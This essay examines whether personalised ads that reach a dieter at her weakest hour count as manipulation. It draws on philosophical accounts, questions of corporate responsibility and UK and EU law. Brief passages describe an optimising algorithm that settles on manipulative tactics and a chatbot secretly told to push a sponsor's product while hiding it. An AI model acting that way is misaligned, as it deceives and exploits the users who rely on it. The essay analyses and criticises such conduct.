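In 2014 Michael Cholbi connected manipulation with ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that a person whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect her considered values. This would help explain how repeated ads could manipulate Ruth. By the tenth croissant ad of the evening, she might decide to order without any struggle.

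The evidence for ego depletion has since become much weaker. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues reported that 23 laboratories had repeated one of the standard experiments with more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. The experiment tested only a few minutes of mental effort, so months of ads could still weaken people's resolve. But Cholbi's argument now needs other evidence that resisting temptation makes people worse at resisting it later.

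### When nobody means to mislead

If the bakery's assistant had watched Ruth for a year, learned that she gives in at about ten, and rung her doorbell at that time on Thursday with a tray of croissants, most people would find this manipulative. The advertising system does something similar using records of her past orders, but nobody involved plans, as the assistant does, to reach her when she is likely to give in.

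Most of the accounts require the manipulator to intend something, which is a problem when an algorithm chooses the tactics. Susser and colleagues say that somebody must intend to hide the influence, Renzo's manipulator must intend to interfere with a person's reasons, and Noggle's 1996 manipulator must intend to lead the person astray. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones increase purchases. It could arrive at tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

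If manipulation requires an intention that software lacks, a firm could avoid the charge of manipulation by letting a model find the tactics that its staff would be ashamed to choose. Dropping the requirement of intention seems to go too far, since the smell from a bakery might then count as manipulating everyone who walks past. Some philosophers compromise by saying that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like".

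According to *Introduction and overview of chapters*, which opens a book on online manipulation, many people feel angry or disappointed when another person manipulates them, but confused, powerless or fatigued when it happens online. They may not even know whom to be angry with.

A weaker kind of intention might be enough for manipulation. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator can just want to get her way and be reckless about how she does it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them, although she doesn't consciously intend to. These arguments concern people who don't understand their own motives. A ranking model has no motives, so the arguments don't apply to it directly, but they might apply to the company that trained it.

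Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, raises another objection to Noggle's 1996 account. Werner imagines Egon, who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Egon lies, flatters and plays on people's emotions, but on Noggle's account he never manipulates anyone, because he never leads them away from what he thinks is ideal for them. The account therefore makes people harder to accuse of manipulation the more self-centred they are, when surely it should make them easier to accuse.

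The account can also classify decent behaviour as manipulation. Werner describes a racist school principal who thinks a certain student ought to stay uneducated but one day, out of professional habit, helps her. By his own standards he is leading her astray, so on this account he would count as manipulating her.

A commercial Egon might be a marketing director who sincerely believes that anyone's ideal evening includes a delivery from her company. Believing this more firmly shouldn't clear her of the charge of manipulation. Noggle has since suggested using the influencer's standards to judge individual people and objective standards for questions of policy. Werner objects that this would leave two concepts of manipulation with no clear connection between them. For advertising, though, the division has a practical advantage, because people could assess what a system does to dieters without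 first finding out what its engineers believed.

### Influence that doesn't care about reasons

In Klenk's view, a manipulator is careless about whether the chosen method helps the other person see her reasons. He compares this with what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

Klenk's main test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one hadn't revealed any reasons. Mark would have used whatever made Carola eat, so he manipulates her. A politician also manipulates voters if he gives them excellent arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment and would have said something else if that had won more votes. Both can manipulate without wanting anyone to make a mistake.

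This describes an ad auction well. To use invented figures, suppose the bakery bids $2 for an order and supplies two versions of its ad. One gives the ingredients and the sugar content, and has a predicted order rate of 2%. The other shows steam rising from a croissant and has a predicted rate of 3%. With equal quality scores, the first is worth 4 cents a showing and the second 6 cents, so the system shows Ruth the second. The calculation doesn't include whether either version helps her see her reasons. A company can be careless when it uses a model without checking how the model gets its results, even though the model itself can't be careless in the way a person can.

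But the test would also condemn the other version. If the ingredients had brought in more orders, the system would have shown Ruth the ingredients with the same indifference. Klenk says a marketer can put up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine without manipulating anyone, even if he doesn't care about the aims of everyone who walks past. But that poster would fail his test if an auction chose it purely for its click rate. The ad for the cookery class would fail too, as would nearly everything else on Instagram.

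Klenk uses the word "manipulation" broadly. He thinks that lovers may legitimately manipulate each other, that parents often manipulate young children, and that manipulation is wrong only when the situation calls for persuasion. His account is consistent, but it makes calling Ruth's ad manipulative a weak criticism. We would still need to explain why the ad is worse than one for garden chairs, and we would probably mention her resolution and the hour, which Noggle's mistake account already covers.

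Cohen doubts that any single definition will work. He treats manipulation as a matter of degree, depending on features such as whether the influence exploits a psychological weakness, how transparent it is, whether it has effects the target doesn't want, and how much it differs from what people expect in that situation. Ruth's ad would fall somewhere in the middle. It exploits a weakness and has an effect she regrets, but she can see that it is an ad, and people expect ads on Instagram.

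Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint. In Ruth's case, that feature is the use of an hour when she tends to act against her own judgement. Someone can object to this without first deciding whether Carola's lunch was a mistake.

The table shows how the accounts apply to three ads. The croissant ad is honest and labelled, and a system sends it to Ruth at ten o'clock without anyone knowing about her diet. The diet-pill ad claims that a pill melts fat, which its seller knows is false. In the third, a company has told a chatbot to recommend a sponsor's product and hide that it is doing so, as Salvi and colleagues did with books.

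| Account | Croissant ad | False diet-pill claim | Covert sponsored advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Only the timing, and only if someone means to hide it | Yes | Yes |
| Interference with reasons (Renzo) | Only if someone intends it | Yes | Yes, if the company means to steer people away from their reasons |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Only if the advertiser thinks Ruth shouldn't order | Yes | Yes |
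| Trickery against self-interest (Barnhill) | Depends on whether such ads are usually bad for people like Ruth | Yes | Yes, if such advice usually works against people's interests |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | Hardly, unless it keeps coming back | No | No |
| Deception or playing on a weakness (Rudinow) | Only if someone aims at her weakness | Yes | Yes |
| Inducing a mistake (Noggle, 2020 and later) | Yes, if she orders against her judgement and the campaign depends on such lapses | Yes | Yes |
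| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | Yes, like most ads chosen by auction | Yes | Yes |

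## Is it wrong to profit from weak will, and who is answerable?

Even if the ad manipulates Ruth, it may not be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and few people would condemn him. An ad might also be wrong without fitting any definition of manipulation. Economists and philosophers argued about when advertising is wrong long before ads were personalised, and much of their dispute concerned autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own judgement.

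### Whose desire is it?

Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, argued that businesses can't take credit for satisfying wants they have created. He compared economists who call for ever more production to a man who collects money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full. Galbraith thought wants that depend on advertising can't be very urgent, because a hungry man doesn't need an ad to know he wants food.

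Hayek (1961) replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* that people learn nearly all their wants from others. Nobody would want to read Jane Austen if nobody had ever written a novel, and schools try to give children a taste for literature, but that doesn't make novels unimportant. Hayek also pointed out that each producer competes with many others and is only one influence on its customers, so it can't determine what any of them will want. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if it could.

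Hayek was right that a desire can matter even if it came from somebody else, and an ad that Ruth ignores on 97 nights out of 100 does not determine what she wants. But her complaint is that the ad makes her more likely to give in to a craving when she thinks she should resist it, not that the bakery gave her a taste for croissants, which she has liked for years. Galbraith's criticism applies better to ads that present pastry as self-care, because they are meant to change her goal.

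Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, accepted Hayek's point and looked for another way to tell which desires are a person's own. Using Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, he asked whether the person accepts the desire or disowns it. He thought people accept most of the desires that ads give them, and cited as evidence that he often bought the same product again "without regret or remorse". But one endlessly repeated commercial had made him want a steak sauce, a desire he disowned, and he held that an ad violates people's autonomy when it leads them to act on a desire like that.

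Ruth is one of Arrington's exceptions. She also buys the same product again and again, but she regrets it, and the delivery firm's records contain only the purchases. Arrington, who set out to defend advertising, even thought that people act under compulsion when they do something on impulse despite knowing a good reason not to. His example is buying a sports car while knowing that the family will go short of food. By that test Ruth's order was compulsive. This is more than her case needs, and it seems too strong, because it would turn every act of weak will into a compulsion, and she usually manages to refuse.

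Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, argued that persuasive advertising removes the possibility of decision. He was thinking mainly of ads that work on desires people don't know they have. If an ad sells cola by stirring an unconscious longing for youth, the buyer can't weigh that longing against anything. Ruth knows exactly what she is craving, so this argument doesn't fit her case. Crisp also claimed that many people have a strong second-order desire that others not manipulate them without their knowledge and for no good reason. This applies better to Ruth, who may not know why the ad appears at ten and is unlikely to consider the bakery's sales a good reason.

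### Would Ruth accept how the ad works?

Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, takes a position between Arrington and Crisp. He borrows a test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process by which it developed, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. Her reflection must be at least minimally rational, uninhibited and free of self-deception.

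Some manipulation passes this test. Aylsworth imagines Ricardo, who keeps returning to the same few outlets despite telling a news site he wants to read a wider range of views. The site shows him ads hinting that reading widely is sexy, and they work, although he thinks he just enjoys the articles. Aylsworth also imagines Samantha, who tells a social network she wants to stop smoking. It shows her ads that link smoking with low status, and she buys nicotine patches. Both campaigns seem wrong on Crisp's argument. Aylsworth thinks Ricardo and Samantha might accept them because the ads served their stated aims, though he admits that Ricardo might be appalled to learn how the ads influenced him.

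Aylsworth also considers someone who wants to be rid of her cravings for junk food but sees one junk food ad after another. She would presumably resist the ads' influence if she paid attention to it, so the desires they produce aren't her own. He adds that few people would accept somebody else's profit as a good reason for manipulating their desires. His view therefore still implies that most current manipulative advertising is wrong.

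Unless Ruth has told the platform that she doesn't want pastry ads, it has to guess whether she would accept them, and it earns more by guessing that she doesn't mind. It can infer very little from her agreement to its general terms years ago, since she wasn't then considering whether she wanted to see croissant ads at ten o'clock.

The test is about how a desire developed, and Ruth may be happy with how she came to love croissants. She objects to the way the ad revives that desire at a bad moment, so we have to apply the test to Thursday's craving rather than her general taste for pastry.

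Maya, who has anorexia, might welcome ads that strengthened her wish to lose weight. Aylsworth recognises a similar problem. He would be glad of an app that manipulated him into exercising, but says he would also have to ask whether his wish to exercise reflected an unhealthy body image that others had forced on him. Maya's illness may prevent her from asking that question clearly, and a platform that has only her stated goal can't tell whether she has asked it.

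### Three grounds for objecting

In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), Cass Sunstein gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. On Kantian grounds, it resembles lying because it deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. On welfarist grounds, it replaces the choices of people who probably know most about their own lives with those of outsiders who know less. Ruth could also object that the ad takes unfair advantage of a weakness.

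The complaint about agency is that the bakery makes Ruth's ability to act serve its own purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo thinks manipulation uses people in a special way, because the manipulator needs them to keep deliberating and choosing. Ruth opens the app, picks the croissants and pays, so her own choices serve the bakery's aim and defeat hers.

Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with why manipulation is wrong. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since romance often involves a good deal of it. This is a fair reply to a general condemnation of manipulation. It is much weaker in Ruth's case once she has told the platform what she doesn't want, because she has then rejected this particular influence.

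Sunstein's point about knowledge doesn't fully apply to Ruth, because the advertising system may predict what she will do on Thursday evening better than she can. But it predicts what she will buy, and may have no record of her blood sugar or of how she feels on Fridays. Nor is the bakery trying to judge what is good for her. A simpler complaint about welfare is that the ad leaves her worse off than if she hadn't seen it. That may not be true if she would have ordered anyway, or if the diet was harming her.

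Taking unfair advantage of people doesn't always leave them worse off. A taxi driver who finds a woman stranded in the snow and charges her $500 for a two-mile ride exploits her need, even though she may gain by accepting. Whether a seller exploits a customer's weak will depends on how it makes its money. A bakery that sells to people who like croissants, and happens to sell some to Ruth, isn't exploiting her, but a firm that depends on finding people at the hour when they give in is closer to the driver. *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication*, an article on consumer protection, warns that targeting personal characteristics makes people easier to persuade and can create new vulnerabilities.

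Suppose Ruth wakes on Friday delighted that she ordered the croissants. She is no worse off and may be better off, although the campaign as a whole could still do harm if most dieters who order regret it. Her delight doesn't answer the complaint about agency, because she can like the croissants and still object to how the ad worked, just as a man can be happily married to someone he met through a friend's lie and still resent the lie. But that complaint is much weaker if she learns that the system chose ten o'clock because she tends to give in then, and she doesn't mind. Whether the firm took unfair advantage depends on why she ordered. It profited from a weakness if she ordered against her judgement and happened to enjoy it, but not if she reconsidered her diet and decided to have a treat.

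On most nights Ruth sees the ad and scrolls past. If Gul and Pesendorfer are right that resisting temptation takes effort, these nights can matter more than the lapses. Suppose each lapse costs her 20 units of welfare and each successful struggle costs 1. Over 100 nights with three lapses, the lapses cost her 60 units and the struggles 97. (These figures are invented, and if she barely notices the ad on most nights, the second total would be far smaller.)

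A failed attempt can also be disrespectful, as a lie is even when nobody believes it, but only if somebody was trying to get her to act against her judgement. The bakery gains nothing from the nights when she resists. But if the bakery pays each time the ad is shown, rather than for each order, the platform earns money from her struggle whether or not she gives in.

When nobody knows about Ruth's diet, the loss of welfare is the most convincing of these objections, because it doesn't depend on what anyone knew or intended. Once she has told the company about her diet, ignoring her is disrespectful even if the harm is small.

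### Responsible adults, shop windows and free services

Advertisers can reply that adults are responsible for what they buy. Ruth would agree, which is why she is annoyed with herself on Friday. But her responsibility doesn't remove anyone else's. If a man tells a barman that he has given up drinking, and the barman pours him a whisky every night anyway, each is responsible for what he did. The reply is stronger against the claim that sellers must answer for every purchase a customer regrets, since no bakery could stay open under that rule. It doesn't cover young children, who in Aylsworth's view probably can't reflect rationally on the desires that ads create in them.

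Another defence is that shops have always displayed sweets. Holmen (2023), in *Is it getting too personal?*, argues that personalised ads threaten autonomy no more than generic ones do. He imagines a shop where he always buys shoes with laces. One day he picks a pair that comes without them, and the assistant, remembering his earlier purchases, offers him a selection of laces. The assistant has done nothing wrong by predicting what he wants without asking permission. Holmen adds that an ad for one shampoo leaves people free to buy another.

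Holmen is right that prediction isn't wrong in itself. But suppose a customer has told a shop assistant that she is in debt and mustn't buy more shoes, and he rings her on payday evening because that is when she usually gives in. He is using his prediction against an aim she has told him about. This would be objectionable with or without a computer, so Holmen may also be right that personalisation is not what makes such influence wrong.

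Personal data can still make the harm much more common. Suppose ten of the 1,000 people who pass the bakery's window are struggling with a resolution at that moment. A system that picks the 1,000 people most likely to order might reach 100 who are struggling (again, the figures are invented). The ad may tempt each of them no more than the window would, but it tempts ten times as many. The experiments on online advertising don't show how well real systems find such people.

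Repetition makes a small chance add up. If an ad has a 1% chance each night of causing an order that Ruth wouldn't otherwise have placed, the chance of at least one such order in 100 nights is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This assumes that each night is independent of the others. If a bakery on her way home tempted her every day, she could take another street, but the ad appears among her friends' posts. Ordering also makes the ad more likely to come back, whereas buying from the bakery wouldn't change its window. And the age of a practice doesn't show that people accept it, since parents have complained for decades about sweets at supermarket checkouts.

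Platforms can also point out that free services need revenue, but they could still earn some by replacing the croissant ad with another. In the earlier auction example, showing her the croissant ad was worth 6 cents and the cookery class ad 4. Showing the cookery class ad instead would cost the platform 2 cents, so the need for revenue can justify at most that difference. The loss would be larger for someone whose other ads were worth very little.

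If part of a service's revenue comes from purchases people make against their own judgement, those with the weakest self-control pay more than their share for something everyone else gets free. A subscription would avoid this but shut out people who can't afford it, so it isn't obviously fairer.

### When nobody chose Ruth

Arrington held that one person controls another only if he intends the other to do a particular thing and intends to ensure that everything necessary for it is in place. He thought it more natural to say that a car company hopes, rather than intends, that a certain number of people will buy its car. The bakery likewise hopes for orders without having Ruth in mind, and the software that selected her can't be held responsible for anything.

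Someone may still be responsible. We blame a man who lets a fierce dog loose in a park, even though he doesn't choose whom it bites. How much we blame him depends on what he wanted, what he knew and what he could easily have found out.

Few sellers intend to make their customers unhappy, but a seller can still intend a lapse that has that effect. In the worst case, a company relies on such lapses by targeting people who have just given up sugar, at the hour when their resolve usually weakens. The company couldn't excuse itself by saying it hoped they would enjoy the food.

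A company merely foresees harm when it expects some people to lapse but has a different aim. Every bakery does this, and selling cake is still a decent business. Foreseen harm is harder to excuse when it is serious, when the company can tell who will be affected, and when preventing it would cost little. Meta's staff recorded that people who click on scam ads tend to see more of them, so the company could foresee this harm.

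A company that doesn't check whether its ads cause harm is unaware of harm it could have discovered. This is close to the carelessness Klenk describes, and it differs from recklessness, which is knowing of a risk and ignoring it. A bakery with one shop has no practical way to learn how its ads affect dieters, but a large platform already runs experiments to measure sales. It could run one on volunteers who are dieting, without recording everyone's diet.

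Advertisers should answer for the choices they still make, including the product, the wording, the hours when their ads run and the customer lists they upload. A betting firm that uploads the details of people who have asked it to close their accounts can't blame the algorithm when those people see its ads. A neighbourhood bakery that set a delivery area and a budget has much less to answer for.

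The platform has the largest share of the responsibility because it holds the records, chooses what the system optimises for and can compare results across many advertisers. Advertisers were mostly responsible for the choice of audience when they made it themselves, but that responsibility shifts to platforms as they take over the choice.

It isn't always clear what a company knows, because its records may contain facts that no employee has read. If Ruth once mentioned her diet in a message to a friend, it would be odd to say that Meta knew about it, and she might be horrified if it did. But if Meta asked her to list the ads she didn't want, and she listed pastries, the fact that nobody had read her answer would not excuse showing her pastry ads.

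According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. This helps explain why a chatbot company has less excuse than the bakery or the social network. Ruth expects a bakery to try to sell her things, but she went to the chatbot for help with giving up sugar.

Individual engineers usually know less than the company as a whole. One makes the predictions slightly more accurate and another speeds up the auction, and neither has any reason to think about Ruth. The people who decide what the system maximises and which results to measure, often managers, are far more responsible. If an engineer notices that people trying to stop gambling are seeing more betting ads, she should report it. If her manager tells her to leave it alone, most of the blame for what follows is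 his.

Blaming companies only for harm they know about would reward them for not looking. A platform that studied its effect on dieters would produce documents that critics could quote, as senators did with Facebook's research on teenagers' emotions, while one that never looked could truthfully say it had no evidence of harm. It would be fairer to treat failing to look as a fault in itself when the possible harm is serious and checking is easy, and to give some credit to a company that looks and acts on what it finds.

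## What does the law protect?

Between 2017 and early 2019, Sky Betting and Gaming sent personalised offers to a customer who was gambling compulsively. The customer, identified in court only as RTM, later recovered and sued the company. He argued that it had used his data unlawfully and that its marketing had made him gamble and lose more. English judges have disagreed about whether he consented to the marketing.

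### A gambler ticks the boxes

In the UK, a company generally needs consent to send marketing emails or to place cookies, the small files that track what people do online. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK kept its own version of after Brexit, defines consent as an indication of a person's wishes that is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The company has to prove that it had consent.

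The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) sets out the history. RTM activated his account in April 2017 and clicked "accept and close" on a notice about cookies. The marketing began in late July. The company's records showed that he had opted in two days earlier, but he couldn't remember doing so. In March 2018 the company began asking customers to consent again. Its records showed RTM scrolling through the terms and the privacy notice, ticking four boxes and choosing to keep his marketing preferences as they were. He said he hadn't read the notice, and that if he ticked anything, it was to make the material go away.

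Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in his favour in the High Court in January 2025. She accepted that he had the legal capacity to consent and that he wanted the marketing, "even perhaps craved it". But she held that the company needed to show that he had either genuinely understood and agreed, or made an autonomous choice not to bother with the details. She found that his gambling problem had impaired his decisions too much for either. Information Rights and Wrongs' *"Consent" must be assessed objectively, says Court of Appeal* (2026) quotes her description of a small group of gamblers for whom consent notices "meant nothing other than barriers to gambling to be overcome".

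The judge distinguished wanting the marketing from freely agreeing to it, much as Frankfurt distinguished an addict's craving from the desire the addict wants to act on. She acknowledged that the balance might be a fine one, and that no company could entirely remove the risk of marketing to someone like RTM.

### Why the Court of Appeal disagreed

The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned her decision on 21 April 2026. Lord Justice Warby, who gave the leading judgment, held that consent is an outward signal, such as ticking a box. A company must prove that the customer gave the signal and that it met the four conditions in the definition, but it doesn't have to prove what was in the customer's mind. RTM's vulnerability was therefore irrelevant to whether he had consented.

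Warby started with the law's definition of consent as an "indication". He read the four conditions as being about what the company and the customer communicated and the general relationship between them. On this reading, consent is informed if the company explained clearly what it would do with the data, even if the customer skipped the explanation. Consent may not be free if the company makes people accept marketing to use the service, or has power over them as a group, as an employer has over its staff. Warby found support in a ruling by the EU's highest court against an online lottery, which had counted people as consenting if they didn't untick a pre-ticked box. That court objected that customers hadn't taken any action, and didn't ask what each customer was thinking.

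Warby also thought the High Court's test was unworkable. Any customer might have an addiction that the company couldn't discover, so no company could be sure it had consent. Sellers of alcohol would face the same risk, as would any firm whose customer ticked a box under threat from a blackmailer. He doubted that legislators had meant to create rules that nobody could be certain of following. The test also seemed to treat consent as a matter of degree, with no way to measure it or decide how much was enough. And the law generally holds adults with mental capacity to their decisions, even unwise ones.

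The Court of Appeal also objected on procedural grounds, because Collins Rice had devised the test herself and Sky Betting hadn't had a fair chance to argue against it.

Warby's argument from certainty is strongest when a company has no way of knowing about an addiction. Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, both proposed a compromise in which a customer's addiction would matter if the company knew or ought to have known about it. Warby rejected this too, because a court would have to examine the company's state of mind as well as the customer's, and the company might have to prove that it didn't know. So a company can know that a customer is addicted and still have his valid consent, and any protection has to come from another rule.

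Companies still have to meet the objective test. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that a company's line of business and the kinds of people it deals with can affect what the test requires. For example, the company may need to use simpler language. Many gambling companies seem not to meet much more basic requirements. The Information Commissioner reprimanded Sky Betting in 2024 for placing some advertising cookies before visitors agreed to them, according to SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case* (2026). Swansea University's *Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds* (2026) reports that 86% of UK-licensed gambling websites breached the GDPR.

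### What RTM can still argue

Warby suggested two arguments that RTM hadn't made. If a customer tells a company about an affliction that casts real doubt on his ability to choose freely, ticking a box might not count as "unambiguous" consent. Even if his consent is valid, using his data might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something had overborne his will or compromised his ability to choose. A court could then consider whether the company had broken the gambling regulator's code on protecting vulnerable people.

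These remarks don't bind later courts. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, points out that the ambiguity argument seems to apply only if the customer told the company, whereas the fairness argument could also apply if the company should have noticed the signs. That difference could matter a great deal for betting firms, which can see a customer's deposits and losses.

A company can sometimes use data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" in doing so. Sky Betting's lawyers also conceded that a gambling company can't use this ground to justify marketing to someone it has reason to know is a problem gambler.

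The case has to go back to the High Court to decide RTM's remaining claims that Sky Betting used his data unfairly and broke other data protection principles. But the Supreme Court gave him partial permission to appeal on 28 September 2026. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists three issues without specifying which the court will hear. One is whether consent is purely objective, and the other two concern procedure. Warby's test is therefore the law for now, but the Supreme Court may change it.

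Negligence claims against gambling companies have had little success. In November 2026 the High Court dismissed a claim by the widow of Luke Ashton, who argued that Betfair had failed to identify and respond to her husband's gambling and had contributed to his death. *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the court refused to turn the regulator's code into a duty of care. A lawyer interviewed in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) thought the ruling mattered mainly because it further limited when a court will treat a company as knowing about a customer's disorder. In an earlier case, *Gibson v Betfair*, the gambler lost because the courts found that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known about his problem. The law firm CMS concludes from that case that gambling companies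 must follow their licence conditions but owe customers no general duty of care.

The law would probably not help Ruth much. If she once agreed to personalised ads, her weakness at ten o'clock doesn't undo her consent. Telling the platform that she is giving up sugar might not help either, because having a goal doesn't mean she is unable to choose. She would have a better argument if she told it that she couldn't stop herself ordering when she saw these ads, but a judge might still hesitate to compare ordering croissants with compulsive gambling. Maya, who has anorexia, would have a much stronger argument if she disclosed her illness and the company kept using her data to sell her diet plans.

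### Health data and advertising to children

The EU's Digital Services Act bans some uses of data whether or not the person has agreed to them. Under Article 26(3), online platforms may not show ads based on profiling that uses especially sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Platforms must also disclose who paid for each ad, the main criteria used to choose who sees it and how users can change those criteria. This could give Ruth some idea of why she sees croissant ads at ten.

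Under the ban on sensitive data, a message about Ruth's doctor's warning counts as health data, but a record of her pastry orders probably doesn't. The platform therefore can't use her blood sugar to target her, but it can use her Thursday croissant orders, which are enough to target her with pastry ads. The ban might also make it harder to help her, because a platform that used her blood sugar problem to replace pastry ads with others would arguably be using health data to choose the ads she sees.

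The ban also applies only to platforms that publish their users' posts. It probably doesn't cover ads in a private conversation with a chatbot, where Ruth was most open about her diet.

Article 28(2) bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are under 18. Ruth is too old to benefit, but the ban is simple enough for outsiders to test. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues tested it on TikTok in December 2025 (*The DSA's Blind Spot*, 2026).

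The researchers set up automated accounts in pairs, giving one account the birth date of a 16- or 17-year-old and the other that of a 20- or 21-year-old. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender and interest, and all of them connected through Germany. Each account spent a day searching for videos about its interest, then an hour a day on TikTok for ten days. It watched, liked and saved videos on its topic and skipped the rest. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, assigned to politics, because they couldn't classify its videos reliably. TikTok showed the remaining three pairs 7,095 videos, of which an AI model classified 1,346 as advertising. Two researchers separately checked a sample of 113 videos and agreed with the model roughly 90% of the time about whether a video was an ad and, if so, what type.

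The audit separated ads that TikTok was paid to show from promotional posts by influencers and brands. The Digital Services Act defines an advertisement as something a platform presents in return for payment, so the ban doesn't apply if a make-up company pays an influencer and TikTok recommends the video for free.

To measure profiling, Solarova and colleagues compared each account with the other accounts in its age group:

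profiling effect = share of its ads that matched its interest − share of the others' ads that were on that topic

For example, 136 of the 148 promotional posts shown to the 16-year-old interested in beauty were about beauty, or 91.9%. For the other two minors, the figure was 5 out of 89, or 5.6%. The profiling effect was therefore about 86 percentage points. The table gives the results for all six accounts:

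| Account | Paid ads that matched its interest | Promotional posts that matched its interest | Profiling effect for promotional posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, aged 16 | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 | 86 points |
| Beauty, aged 21 | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 | 60 points |
| Fitness, aged 17 | None shown | 40 of 45 | 84 points |
| Fitness, aged 20 | 58 of 301 | 214 of 233 | 67 points |
| Gaming, aged 16 | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 | 93 points |
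| Gaming, aged 21 | 49 of 208 | 82 of 93 | 87 points |

TikTok showed the three minors 28 paid ads in total and the three adults 515. The minors' paid ads had no consistent connection with their interests, although 28 ads are too few to be sure. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok was complying with the ban. The audit can't show that the ban caused the difference, because it has no figures from before the law or from outside the EU.

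Nearly all of the 237 promotional posts shown to minors matched the minor's interest, and only 14 carried the label that TikTok requires. Solarova and colleagues stress that the profiling effect for these posts was five to eight times as large as for the paid ads shown to adults. That overstates the problem, because it compares TikTok's recommendations with its ad system. The accounts liked every video on their topic, so TikTok filled their feeds with it, and a feed full of make-up videos will contain a lot of make-up promotion. The adults' promotional posts also closely matched their interests, and the audit used only one account for each age and interest, so it can't establish that minors were worse off than adults.

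It does show that a ban covering only paid ads leaves out most of the advertising that these minors saw. Solarova and colleagues want the EU to define advertising by its commercial purpose, extend the ban on profiling minors to everything that definition covers, and make platforms find and label unlabelled ads. A rule written to protect Ruth's goal would have the same gap if it covered only paid ads, because she could still see an influencer eating an almond croissant that a bakery had supplied for free.

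### Vulnerable consumers and harmful AI

EU consumer law covers influencers as well as paid ads. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans hidden marketing and practices that mislead or unduly pressure people. A court normally judges a practice by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. In 2024 the EU's highest court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions.

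The Directive gives extra protection to groups that are especially vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. It also treats knowingly exploiting a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgement as a sign of an aggressive practice. A company that targeted Maya with diet plans because of her anorexia could break these rules. But a healthy adult who is cutting out sugar, like Ruth, isn't obviously infirm or credulous, and being tired on a Thursday is unlikely to count as a misfortune. Consumer law therefore protects Ruth much better from a false claim that the croissants are sugar-free than from an accurate picture of a croissant.

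Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned some manipulative AI systems. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Another ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

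Both bans apply if distorting behaviour is either the aim of the system or its effect. A company can therefore break them without intending the result, a case that many philosophical definitions of manipulation have difficulty handling. The harm can also build up over time. But according to the Act's introductory text, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation, and a few unwanted croissants are unlikely to count as significant harm. Ruth also knows what she is buying, so it would be hard to show that the ad impaired her ability to make an informed decision. A system that learned to send betting offers to people in debt would be much more likely to break the second ban.

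The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design, manipulative interfaces and personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. Its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before the Act could help Ruth.

### Broken promises in America, croissants in Britain

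In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to many people can count as substantial injury. Ruth would have difficulty showing that she couldn't reasonably avoid hers, because she scrolls past the ad on most nights. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices, and the ad Ruth sees is honest.

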